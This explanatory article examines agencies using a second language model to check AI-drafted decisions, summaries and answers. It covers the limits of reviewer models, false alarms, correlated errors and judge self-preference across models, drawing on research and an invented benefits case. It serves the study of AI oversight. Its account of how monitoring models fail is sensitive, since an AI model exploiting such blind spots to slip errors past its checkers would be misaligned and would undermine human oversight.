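# Using a second language model to check AI outputs in public administration

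## What it means for one model to check another in a public agency

Public agencies use language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to answer questions from citizens, summarise case files and draft decisions. The models make mistakes, and a caseworker who rereads the whole file to find them loses much of the time the model saved. Some agencies therefore use a second model call to check the output before anyone relies on it. The first model produces the answer, summary or draft, and the reviewing model checks it. The reviewing model may be a different language model or the same one called again with different instructions.

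In an invented case, Maria Keller, a 52-year-old warehouse worker, injures her spine in January and claims a disability benefit in August. The benefit is for people whose condition has kept them from working for at least twelve months, or can be expected to. Her ninety-page file consists of the application form, payslips, her doctor's notes, and a letter in which a hospital specialist writes that she will probably not return to work within two years.

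The agency's first model condenses the file to one page and drafts a courteous refusal. The draft gives the correct date of injury and states that seven months have passed and that Keller therefore does not meet the twelve-month condition. The reviewing model receives the file, the draft and a list of criteria, and returns a pass with two sentences of explanation. An official with forty other cases to clear that day glances at the pass and signs the refusal.

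The refusal is wrong because the rule also counts the months still to come. (*Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) quotes the US Social Security Act's definition of disability, which likewise takes into account how long an impairment can be expected to last.) It is less clear whether the reviewing model failed. If the agency's criteria required only a polite letter whose facts match the file, the model was right to pass it.

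### Why a language model can be fluent and wrong

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Pesch, 2025) explains to administrative lawyers how such models are trained. Developers feed the program large amounts of text with words missing, the program predicts the missing words, and the training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the predictions. Later rounds use questions paired with answers, or feedback from people. The finished model holds statistical relationships between words and has no register of true statements to check a sentence against before producing it.

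So fluent writing is no sign of accuracy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that training on text produces errors even when the text contains none. The paper turns the model into a yes-or-no test of whether a statement is valid, and proves that the model's error rate when generating text is at least roughly twice the test's error rate. The test does badly on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model with only this training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

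Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but most of the benchmarks that developers compete on give one point for a right answer and nothing for that response, so models score higher by guessing. In May 2025 Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

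An obscure exemption in a housing regulation, or an income limit that changed last April, is a similar kind of fact. Supplying the regulation with the question helps but doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because models also make mistakes about text they have just received. For example, when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in each of ten trials.

A reviewing model is trained in the same kind of way as the model it checks, so it can accept a false statement for the same reason the first model produced it. If the two models err on the same cases more often than they would by chance, their errors are correlated, and the second model catches fewer mistakes than it would if its errors were independent.

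### What the reviewing model receives and returns

Having a language model score or grade text is usually called LLM-as-a-judge. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a function that takes the item, the criteria, the type of judgment (one item alone, two side by side, or a whole list to rank) and, optionally, a reference answer. The function returns a result, an explanation and sometimes suggestions for improvement. The result can be a score or a pass or fail.

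Some prompts for such judges are much more detailed than others. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, the judge model receives the task, a reference solution and the solution to grade, with no indication of where that solution came from. It scores several dimensions that add up to 100 points, and 50 is a pass, as in the German state examination. The judge prompt in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) is simpler. It calls for brief reasoning and then a "Yes" or "No", with a warning against letting response length influence the decision.

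Testers usually get the ground truth, meaning the answer they treat as correct, from human experts. Keller's claim has no ground truth, because nobody would need the draft if somebody had already worked out the right decision. Her reviewing model has the file, the draft, the criteria and whatever law the agency chose to supply. Li and colleagues warn that judging without a reference answer gives poor results in fields where the judge lacks the relevant knowledge, and the detailed benefit rules of one country may well be such a field.

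The two sentences of explanation also deserve some suspicion, because they too are generated text and an official will naturally take them as the reasons for the verdict. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* that a model's explanation may not reflect the actual basis of its output, however authoritative it sounds.

Two rates describe how well a reviewing model works. The catch rate is the share of the first model's errors that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags. Neither means much alone, since a reviewer that flags every output catches every error. An agency can also escalate doubtful cases to a person or a stronger checker.

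### Four places to put a reviewer

An agency can first use a second model to check another before launch. It writes questions with known answers, runs them through the first model and has a judge model grade the results, much as *BenGER* does with law examinations. Rystrøm and colleagues recount that New York City launched its MyCity chatbot to guide business owners through local rules without testing it enough on those rules, and the chatbot wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. The judge needs testing too. The *BenGER* team compared theirs with several human graders and five other judge models, and ran it three times to see whether its grades stayed consistent.

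A reviewer can also sit between the first model and the reader. An output guardrail checks a generated answer before the user sees it and can block it. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's question-answering service, has one. Keller's reviewing model is in this position too. So is the software that the US Social Security Administration uses to find possible errors in draft disability decisions, with staff deciding what to do about each flag. A reviewer in this position can spare Keller the refusal, but it has to check every case quickly, and each false alarm takes up somebody's time.

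Auditing a sample afterwards is slower but can be more thorough. It comes too late to help Keller unless the agency reopens her claim, but it can reveal that refusals under the twelve-month rule are wrong unusually often.

Some reviewers check the code that decides cases instead of the cases themselves. Many agencies run automated decision systems, which are software that makes or largely determines official decisions about people. Much of that software applies rules that programmers wrote by hand. Rystrøm and colleagues cite the benefit eligibility platforms of Florida, Texas and California, whose failures typically came from wrongly coded rules or from policy that the software distorted. Suppose Keller's agency had programmed the condition as "months since injury at least 12". The system would then refuse everyone in her position, and each refusal would match its file. A reviewer that compares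 the code with the statute could find the mistake for all of them in a single check.

### Tone, faithfulness and law

Most criteria for checking an agency's text concern one of three things: whether it is civil and safe to send, with no abuse or stranger's personal data in it; whether the file supports what it states; and whether it is legally correct.

Keller's letter passes on tone. It also passes on faithfulness, at least as most people would write that criterion, because every sentence in it has support somewhere in the ninety pages. But the draft omits the specialist's letter and misreads the rule. To catch these errors, a reviewing model needs the text of the rule and has to search the file for the fact that the rule depends on.

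Researchers draw a similar distinction under other names. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates factuality errors, which conflict with what is true of the world, from faithfulness errors, which depart from the prompt or the supplied material. For legal text, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correctness from groundedness, meaning whether the cited authority supports the claim. In one of its examples, the 2024 version of Lexis+ AI, a commercial research tool, cited a real case that no court had overturned. But the answer relied on that case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The answer would have passed both a check that the cited case existed and a check that the answer matched the cited text. An answer can also fail by stating the law correctly but citing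 a case about something else.

In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) measured how much a judge model's verdicts depend on its instructions. Three small models answered 300 general questions each, and a human annotator marked which of the 900 answers contained a factual error. Seven judge models then marked the same answers under different instructions. When GPT-5.4 was told to judge whether a short reference answer supported the response, it flagged 381 of the 499 answers that the annotator had found correct. When it was told to look for contradictions and false claims instead, it flagged 76 of them, but it missed 47 of the 401 answers with errors, up from 4. The change in instructions lowered the false alarm rate from 76% to 15% and the catch rate from 99% to 88%.

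Much of the gap came from answers that added true details missing from the reference. Removing these additions cut the false alarm rate under the first instruction from 52.9% to 23.2%. Claude Opus 4.7's false alarms changed far less between the two instructions, from 84 to 54, so an agency cannot assume that two capable models will apply the same criterion in the same way. The test used trivia questions with one-line references, whereas in casework an agency often wants a strict check that the file supports the answer. The figures still show that the meaning of a pass depends on what the checking model was asked to check.

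### Mass adjudication and the habit of checking samples

Agencies were reviewing their own decisions long before they had language models. Benefits, immigration and veterans' offices practise mass adjudication, which means deciding very large numbers of individual cases, each with its own facts. Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021), in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, report that about 1,500 judges at the US Social Security Administration disposed of more than 750,000 cases in 2018, or about two per judge every working day. In a 2008 survey, 65% of US asylum officers said they lacked the time to decide cases thoroughly. Under such pressure, similar cases get different outcomes depending on who decides them.

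Appeals correct some of this, but they are a poor measure of quality because the people who appeal are not typical. For example, Ho and colleagues point out that detention affects whether an immigrant appeals, however flawed the order. Keller may well believe her letter and not appeal.

Quality assurance is an agency's routine re-examination of its own decisions, mainly to find patterns of error rather than to correct individual cases. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, explained how to do it in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021), a recommendation that shares its title with the study by Ho and colleagues. An agency can review every case, which is impractical at high volume, draw a random sample, over-sample the types of case with known problems, or select particular cases directly. The last two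 methods find more of the errors the agency already suspects but may miss others. ACUS advises that AI tools should support reviewers' judgment, not replace it.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits to around 24.3 million people, runs both a random and a targeted review. It uses the random review to estimate how often payments are wrong. For the latest annual estimates, specially trained staff re-examined 13,043 claims, about one in every 2,000 in payment, according to DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026). The targeted review is meant to correct claims and save money. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reported in *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* that DWP had reviewed 1.15 million Universal Credit claims by March 2025, with about 6,000 staff on the work.

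The results also indicate how much a reviewing model could fix. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that 24 in every 100 claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, are incorrect. Across all benefits, though, fraud and claimants' own mistakes account for most of the money involved, with overpayments of 2.8% of spending. Official error, where the fault is the government's, accounts for overpayments of 0.4% and underpayments of another 0.4%. A model that compares a draft with the file is unlikely to catch a problem when the file itself is false or outdated. It might reduce official error, which would include Keller's refusal.

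Much of a reviewing model's appeal is that it could read every claim, where a human team reads one in 2,000. The agency still needs the human sample to test the model, because live cases have no verified answers to compare against. It can run the model on claims that trained staff have already re-examined and count the errors it catches.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Given the catch rate and the overlap between the two models' mistakes, one can calculate how much error a second check removes. Experiments provide those figures, but usually for questions much more clear-cut than those in a ninety-page file. Government records and pilots show what agencies have built and how staff use it, though describing a guardrail does not measure how well it works. Reports of past failures explain how wrong decisions got through in a particular system, but not how common such failures are. Statutes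 and court rulings on due process, the notice, reasons and hearing that an agency owes a person when it decides against them, establish what Keller could demand but not whether a model can provide it.

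## How much error a second check can remove in theory

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year from drafts written by a language model, and 5% of the drafts are wrong. A second model checks the drafts, and officials correct every wrong draft it flags and sign the rest. If e is the first model's error rate and s is the share of wrong drafts that the second model flags, the share of decisions that are still wrong is e(1 − s).

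The flags include correct drafts as well as wrong ones. With f for the false alarm rate, the share of all drafts that the reviewer flags is es + (1 − e)f. If f is 5%, a strong and a weak reviewer compare as follows:

| Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors left | False alarms | Total flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,750 | 8,750 | 46% |
| 40% | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,750 | 30% |

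Even with the strong reviewer, officials find nothing wrong in more than half of the drafts they reopen. Drafts that pass are still less likely to be wrong than drafts in general. Of all drafts, 5% are wrong, compared with 1.1% of those the strong reviewer passes and 3.2% of those the weak reviewer passes.

*Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical paper on combining unreliable AI calls, describes a check by how often the checker accepts right and wrong answers. The strong reviewer accepts 95% of right drafts and 20% of wrong ones, so a pass multiplies the odds that a draft is right by 4.75, from 19 to 1 to about 90 to 1. If a checker accepts both at the same rate, a pass leaves the odds unchanged. A model that flagged 5% of right drafts and 5% of wrong ones would still produce 5,000 flags a year, each with a two-sentence explanation.

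The share of flagged drafts also differs from the error rate. The strong reviewer flags 8.75% of drafts when 5% are wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to correct for this bias. In the notation used here, the true error rate is the flagged share minus f, divided by s minus f. The agency first has to estimate s and f by having people check a sample of both flagged and passed drafts.

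The table's figures also depend on officials handling every flag correctly. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) adds a probability that a flag leads to a repair. If officials repair only 90% of the errors that the strong reviewer flags, 1,400 errors remain instead of 1,000. The paper assumes that repairs introduce no new errors, which is optimistic for casework. If officials wrongly changed a tenth of the correct drafts that the reviewer flagged, they would add 475 errors.

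### When errors are rare

The more accurate the first model is, the larger the share of the reviewer's flags that are false alarms. Suppose that one draft in a thousand is wrong, and that the reviewer catches 80% of wrong drafts but also flags 1% of correct ones. Out of 100,000 drafts, it will flag 1,079, of which only 80 are wrong.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of judge models at MagicSchool, a company whose AI products serve millions of teachers. The judges looked for problems such as false claims and mishandled student safety. In one comparison, 24 of their 4,002 flags were right. The team then had most of the judges examine each output several times and flag it only if every run found a failure. It also chose a judge model for each type of problem and rewrote the criteria so that only clear, serious cases would fail. After these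 changes, 43 of 88 flags were right.

A stricter threshold for flagging usually lowers the catch rate too. MagicSchool tested for that with 570 invented failures, and the new judges flagged all of them. But the team had designed those cases to be unambiguous, and some of the new criteria required the judge to pass any judgment call. A judge following those criteria could well pass Keller's refusal.

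### Wrongful refusals and wrongful payments

An overall catch rate can also hide who is affected by the remaining errors. Suppose 4,000 of the agency's 5,000 wrong drafts would pay people who do not qualify, and the other 1,000 would refuse people who do. A reviewer that catches 95% of the wrongful payments and 20% of the wrongful refusals catches 4,000 errors in total (3,800 plus 200), which is again 80%. Of the 1,000 errors it misses, 800 are wrongful refusals like Keller's.

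An agency could build such a lopsided reviewer by accident. A wrongful payment may leave a contradiction in the file, such as a payslip that doesn't match the application form. A wrongful refusal may instead depend on something the draft omits, as in Keller's case, and omissions are harder to spot.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports a test in which researchers planted faults in records of AI agents carrying out clinical tasks. A benchmark's standard grader detected 91% of the faults overall but accepted all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check.

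The harms differ as well. A wrongful payment costs public money, some of which the agency may later demand back. A wrongful refusal can leave someone without an income for months. A false alarm on a correct award delays money that somebody is owed, while one on a correct refusal mainly takes up an official's time. So the agency needs one pair of rates for awards and another for refusals. It also has to judge, rather than calculate, how many wrongful payments it would accept to prevent one wrongful refusal.

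### When both models make the same mistake

A second model's test score is enough to estimate how many errors will get past both models only if their errors are independent. Suppose each model is wrong on 5% of claims, the second model decides each claim without seeing the draft, and the agency flags every claim on which the two disagree. If their errors are independent, both models are wrong on 5% of 5% of claims, or 0.25%, so only 250 errors per 100,000 claims get through.

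If the errors are correlated, the share of claims on which both models are wrong is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and r is the correlation between the errors. The first term is what independence would give and the second is the extra overlap. When r is 0 the extra term disappears. When r is 1 and the error rates are equal, the models err on exactly the same claims and the second one is useless.

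If two models each have a 5% error rate and their errors are correlated at r = 0.5, both are wrong on about 2.6% of claims. In 100,000 claims, the second check then misses 2,625 errors, compared with 250 if the errors were independent, and the catch rate falls from 95% to 47.5%. Disagreements also halve, from 9,500 to 4,750, so an agency that took agreement as a sign of quality would rate the correlated pair higher even though it catches fewer errors.

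Under this formula, a less accurate second model can be the better choice. A second model that is wrong on 2% of claims, with r = 0.5, leaves about 1,630 shared errors, while one that is wrong on 5%, with r = 0.1, leaves 725. Measuring r for real pairs of models requires experiments.

An agency that has measured the catch rate on its first model's actual mistakes does not need to adjust that rate for r, because the measurement already includes the overlap. Correlation matters again when the agency adds more checks. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, considers a case in which half the answers are right at the start, and each check accepts every right answer and, on average, 30% of the wrong ones. After five independent checks, 99.8% of the accepted answers would be right. With a correlation of 0.3 between the checks, the figure is 95.3% after five checks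 and still only 98.2% after ten.

The later checks add little because the errors that survive the earlier ones are those that this kind of model is bad at detecting. If a fifth of the agency's 5,000 errors are undetectable by any model of this kind, 1,000 will remain however many checks the agency adds. More checks also produce more false alarms. If five checks each wrongly flag 5% of correct drafts, independently of one another, together they would flag about 21,500 correct drafts.

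Han concludes that changing the model family or the source of evidence helps more than adding checks. The clinical study offers some support. A conventional rule-based program detected 71% of the planted faults, and a majority vote of language-model judges detected 87%. Together they detected 97%, close to the figure of about 96% expected if their misses were independent, so the two methods evidently had different weaknesses.

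### A fault in the record that both models read

Now suppose a clerk scans the specialist's letter into another claimant's file. Keller's first model applies the rule correctly this time, finds no evidence that the injury will last twelve months, and drafts a refusal. The reviewing model applies the rule equally well to the same file and passes the draft. Unless another page in the file mentions the letter, the catch rate for this fault is zero, however capable the reviewing model is.

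An agency can account for undetectable errors when it calculates the overall catch rate. If 30% of wrong drafts come from faults in the record that cannot be detected from the file, a reviewer that catches every other error still catches only 70% of the total, and 1,500 of the 5,000 wrong drafts get through. When one fault defeats both the drafter and the reviewer, engineers call it a common cause failure. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA paper, states that no number of backups can bring the chance of failure below the chance that one event disables them all.

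Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated how shared flawed evidence affects a majority vote among nine AI agents. Each agent normally errs 20% of the time, but in one case in ten they share flawed evidence and each errs 80% of the time. The majority is then wrong in 11.57% of all cases. Checking every case with a verifier that errs 2% of the time, whether or not the evidence is flawed, would reduce the error rate to 2%. If the verifier always fails when the evidence is flawed and errs in 2% of other cases, checking every case leaves an error rate of 11.80%, slightly worse than no check.

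Unanimity offers little protection either. If the flawed evidence makes each agent err 90% of the time, about 24% of unanimous votes are wrong. If an agency escalated only disagreements, no person would review those errors.

A faulty record can also mislead a reviewer that has better evidence. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested judge models on answers that cited an outdated internet standard. The judges received the titles, dates and abstracts of the old standard and its replacement, and had to notice that the newer one had replaced the older. In some runs they also received a line from a record of which standards had been replaced. The researchers had deleted half the entries from that record, so the line wrongly read "in force" for 24 outdated standards.

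Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of those 24 errors from the texts alone, but only 1 when it was given the faulty record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9, and Gemma 4 26B, a smaller open model, from 13 to 0. When warned that the record was incomplete, the three larger models caught most of the errors it had made them miss, but they also raised false alarms again. More capable models are now available and may do better, but an agency that gives its reviewer an official list of current rules should test what happens when the list is out of date.

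One remedy is to give the second check different evidence. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, a study of backup systems in aviation, calls this functional diversity. An aircraft can measure its altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite, and conditions that disturb one instrument may leave the others working. In Keller's case, a functionally diverse check might involve asking the hospital whether it had sent anything. Having another language model read the same scanned pages would not be functionally diverse, because both models would rely on the same evidence.

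### The argument over duplication in government

Public administration had a version of this debate long before language models. In *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, Doran says the dominant academic position is that having two offices do the same job is wasteful, and cites Milton Friedman's proposal to replace overlapping anti-poverty programmes with cash grants.

The political scientist Martin Landau argued the opposite in 1969, in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. The article opens with an emergency landing Landau experienced as a passenger, in which the pilot used other features of the aircraft to compensate for a faulty rudder. Landau thought government offices needed spare capacity of the same kind.

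Landau's argument relied on the mathematician John von Neumann's proof that unreliable parts can form a reliable system if there are enough duplicates. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes Landau's summary, in which redundancy grows by addition while reliability grows by multiplication. If each of two independent brakes fails one time in ten, both fail one time in a hundred, and adding a third reduces that to one in a thousand. Landau also thought that duplication was necessary for noticing mistakes. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that in an organisation with only the minimum number of parts, "error could not be detected".

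That second argument applies well to a pair of models. Without a reviewer, Keller's agency has nothing to compare the draft with, and even an imperfect reviewer will sometimes flag a problem. The argument about multiplication applies poorly, because Landau wanted competing strategies to run separately, and a reviewing model that starts by reading the first model's draft is not separate from it. A model that decides the claim without seeing the draft is more independent, but it still reads the same file and may have been trained on much of the same text.

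Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear security, argued against relying on duplication in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the September 11 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure, and gave three reasons.

Common causes of failure limit how much a backup can help, and the backup itself can introduce some of them. Downer illustrates this with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine fails on one flight in ten, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. The chance of disaster is 2.8% with two engines and 3.9% with four, because the added risk of an explosion outweighs the reduced risk of losing every engine. A reviewing model that can only flag drafts is unlikely to do comparable damage, but one that can rewrite them could, since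 a single outdated income limit in its instructions might turn thousands of correct awards into refusals.

Sagan's second reason was that people relax when they know somebody else is also on watch. He noted that machines in a backup system are usually unaware of one another, and adding a second language model does not make the first less thorough. But the official who signs Keller's letter may check it less carefully because a model has also checked it. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, had already criticised earlier theories for treating agencies' behaviour as fixed, and built a model in which agencies choose how much effort to make.

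How much this matters depends on how good the reviewer is. Suppose an official working alone would catch 60% of the 5,000 errors and leave 2,000. With the strong reviewer from the table, an official who signed every passed draft unread would leave 1,000, which is an improvement. With the weak reviewer, signing unread would leave 3,000, so the agency would be better off without the model. To break even, the official would have to catch a third of the errors the weak reviewer passes.

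Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, made a similar objection to Sagan's own numbers. Sagan had assumed that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so that a force of six is worthless. When Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every guard added, the larger force no longer became worthless, and with a factor of 0.95 it gave almost complete protection. Nobody had data to choose between these assumptions, and Bunn recommended collecting some through exercises with mock attackers. For models that review AI outputs, the comparable data would come from pilots that record how carefully officials read a draft after the model has passed it.

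The third reason was that people take more risks when they feel protected. Sagan's example was the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its 1986 launch, managers at the company that made the booster rockets wanted to postpone because of the cold. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that each joint had a second rubber seal behind the first. The cold made both seals less resilient, and both failed.

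An agency might similarly respond to a reviewing model by giving the first model harder claims, testing it less or assigning more cases to each official. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's three mechanisms for a guard force and found that extra risk-taking alone did not make security worse, though it left the force more exposed to a shared cause of failure. The first model's error rate could rise from 5% to 25% with the strong reviewer, but only to 8.3% with the weak one, before as many errors got through as when the agency had no reviewer.

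## Experiments on whether models make the same mistakes

How many errors get past a second model depends on r, the correlation between the two models' errors. Measuring r requires giving both models the same questions. Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models existed. In some critical systems, such as the wing flap controls of the Airbus A310, they ran two programs written for the same task and compared the outputs. Engineers who calculated the benefit assumed that separately written programs would fail on different inputs.

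### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In 1984, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that programs written independently also fail independently. They published the journal version, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, in 1986. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar readings whether an anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

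Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of cases. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have been expected to fail together on about 127 of the million cases, given their individual failure rates. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight programs failed together on two of those cases. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence.

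About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. These shared faults occurred across both universities, so habits that students picked up at one university don't explain them. In one part of the task, for example, the programs had to work out whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot about 180. The specification was clear, but the mistake was easy to make. The draft of Keller's refusal has a similar fault, because it was based only on the months already past.

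Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one small application, and they accepted that running several versions might still improve reliability, though by less than if their failures were independent. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

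In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared language models' published answers to multiple-choice questions on two leaderboards. The data covered 349 models and 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and 71 models and 14,042 questions on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

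Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, and both get the same ten questions wrong. If they picked among the three wrong options at random, they would give the same wrong answer on about three of the ten. If they give the same wrong answer on six, the measure is 60%, and someone comparing their answers would see a disagreement on only four of the ten.

When two models both answered a HELM question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the Hugging Face questions, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. The chance figure is lower there because most of those questions have ten options. Nearly every pair of models agreed on wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

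Two models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. On HELM, accuracy had a larger effect than company. For two models from different companies, the equation that Kim and colleagues fitted to the HELM data predicts about 60% agreement if both have average accuracy, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. More accurate models make fewer errors, so the number of shared errors may still fall. But an agency that buys the best model from each of two rival companies should not expect their remaining mistakes to differ much.

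The measure is less useful for decisions with only two outcomes. If Keller's claim can only be granted or refused, two models that are both wrong always agree, so it is more useful to measure how often both are wrong. The 60% figure is more relevant to outputs that can be wrong in several ways, such as the amount of an award.

Shared errors also distort the grades when one model marks another's answers. Suppose a judge model is right on 80 of 100 questions and a weaker model is right on 60 of those 80. On the 20 questions that both get wrong, they choose the same wrong option 12 times. The judge then marks 72 of the weaker model's answers as correct, when only 60 are. If the weaker model marks the stronger one's answers instead, it also passes 72, when 80 are correct, because it rejects right answers to questions it got wrong itself. On the leaderboards, Kim and colleagues found that judges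 overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task closer to casework. They rated 450 of the 1,800 pairings by hand and measured how far each model's ratings differed from theirs. These differences had a correlation of about 0.65, even for two models of average accuracy from different companies. In a simulated job market, 20 employers each chose a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the models' rankings were unrelated. Some of these rejections are reasonable, since most employers should turn down a weak applicant. But an applicant misjudged by one model can't rely on another to judge them correctly.

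### Judges that favour models like themselves

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so raw agreement says little about whether they share weaknesses. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that allows for this, called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

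The expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would choose the same answer. For example, two unrelated models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would both be right on 64% of them and choose the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If two real models with that accuracy agree on 75% of the questions, their similarity is (75 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3), or 0.28. Unrelated models would score 0, and the maximum is 1. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that are nearly undecided between A and B count as similar even if one chooses A and the other chooses B.

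Goel and colleagues then had nine judge models mark the written answers of 39 models to hard exam questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between mark and similarity. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, where the researchers could check the answers, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51% right.

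Part of the correlation arises because models that resemble a good judge also tend to be more accurate. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, depending on the judge. Like Kim and colleagues, they also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. This is a problem for agencies because people find a capable model's mistakes harder to spot, which gives them more reason to leave the checking to another model.

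### Whether a differently built judge makes different errors

Both of those studies compared language models with other language models. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language models with decision models as judges. A decision model is a classifier that receives a text and a criterion and returns a probability for each permitted answer, without written reasoning. They tested two, Jev from TypeSafe and the Decider from Perplexity, against three inexpensive language models that reason before they answer: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

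All the judges received the same 5,003 items, each a text paired with one criterion. The items came from seven benchmarks with human judgments and were grouped into nine panels. The texts included chemistry answers, chatbots' replies to health questions, learners' essays and dialogue. Two panels used only yes-or-no criteria, and the other seven used mostly criteria rated on a scale.

Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of those seven panels, 84 items in all. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these items, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. Judges that are all a little too strict would repeat some of one another's errors anyway. To allow for this, the researchers looked at how often each language model gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. From that they calculated that 50.3% of the verdicts would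 have repeated Jev's wrong answer if the errors had been independent.

| Language models used as judges | Repeat Jev's error | Expected if independent | Repeat the Decider's error | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexpensive, one criterion at a time | 96.0% | 50.3% | 86.5% | 47.9% |
| Inexpensive, all criteria at once | 96.8% | 50.7% | 88.1% | 48.9% |
| Higher-priced, one criterion at a time | 94.8% | 52.0% | 79.8% | 47.8% |

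Using higher-priced models from the same three companies made little difference for Jev. These models repeated fewer of the Decider's errors, but still far more than they would have if their errors were independent. Telling the inexpensive models to reason for longer did not help, and they repeated 97.2% of Jev's confident errors. The higher-priced Google and DeepSeek models were older than their cheaper counterparts, and the test did not include any company's top model.

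Because their mistakes overlapped, combining the two kinds of judge gained little. In a cascade, the decision model keeps the items it is confident about and passes the rest to a language model. This can beat the language model alone only if the decision model correctly judges some of the items it keeps that the language model would have got wrong. With the inexpensive models, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers used the human labels to set the confidence threshold. With the higher-priced models, the largest gain over the best single judge in either price group was 1.7 points. Cascades did save money, because the language models cost between 16 and 357 times as much as the decision models.

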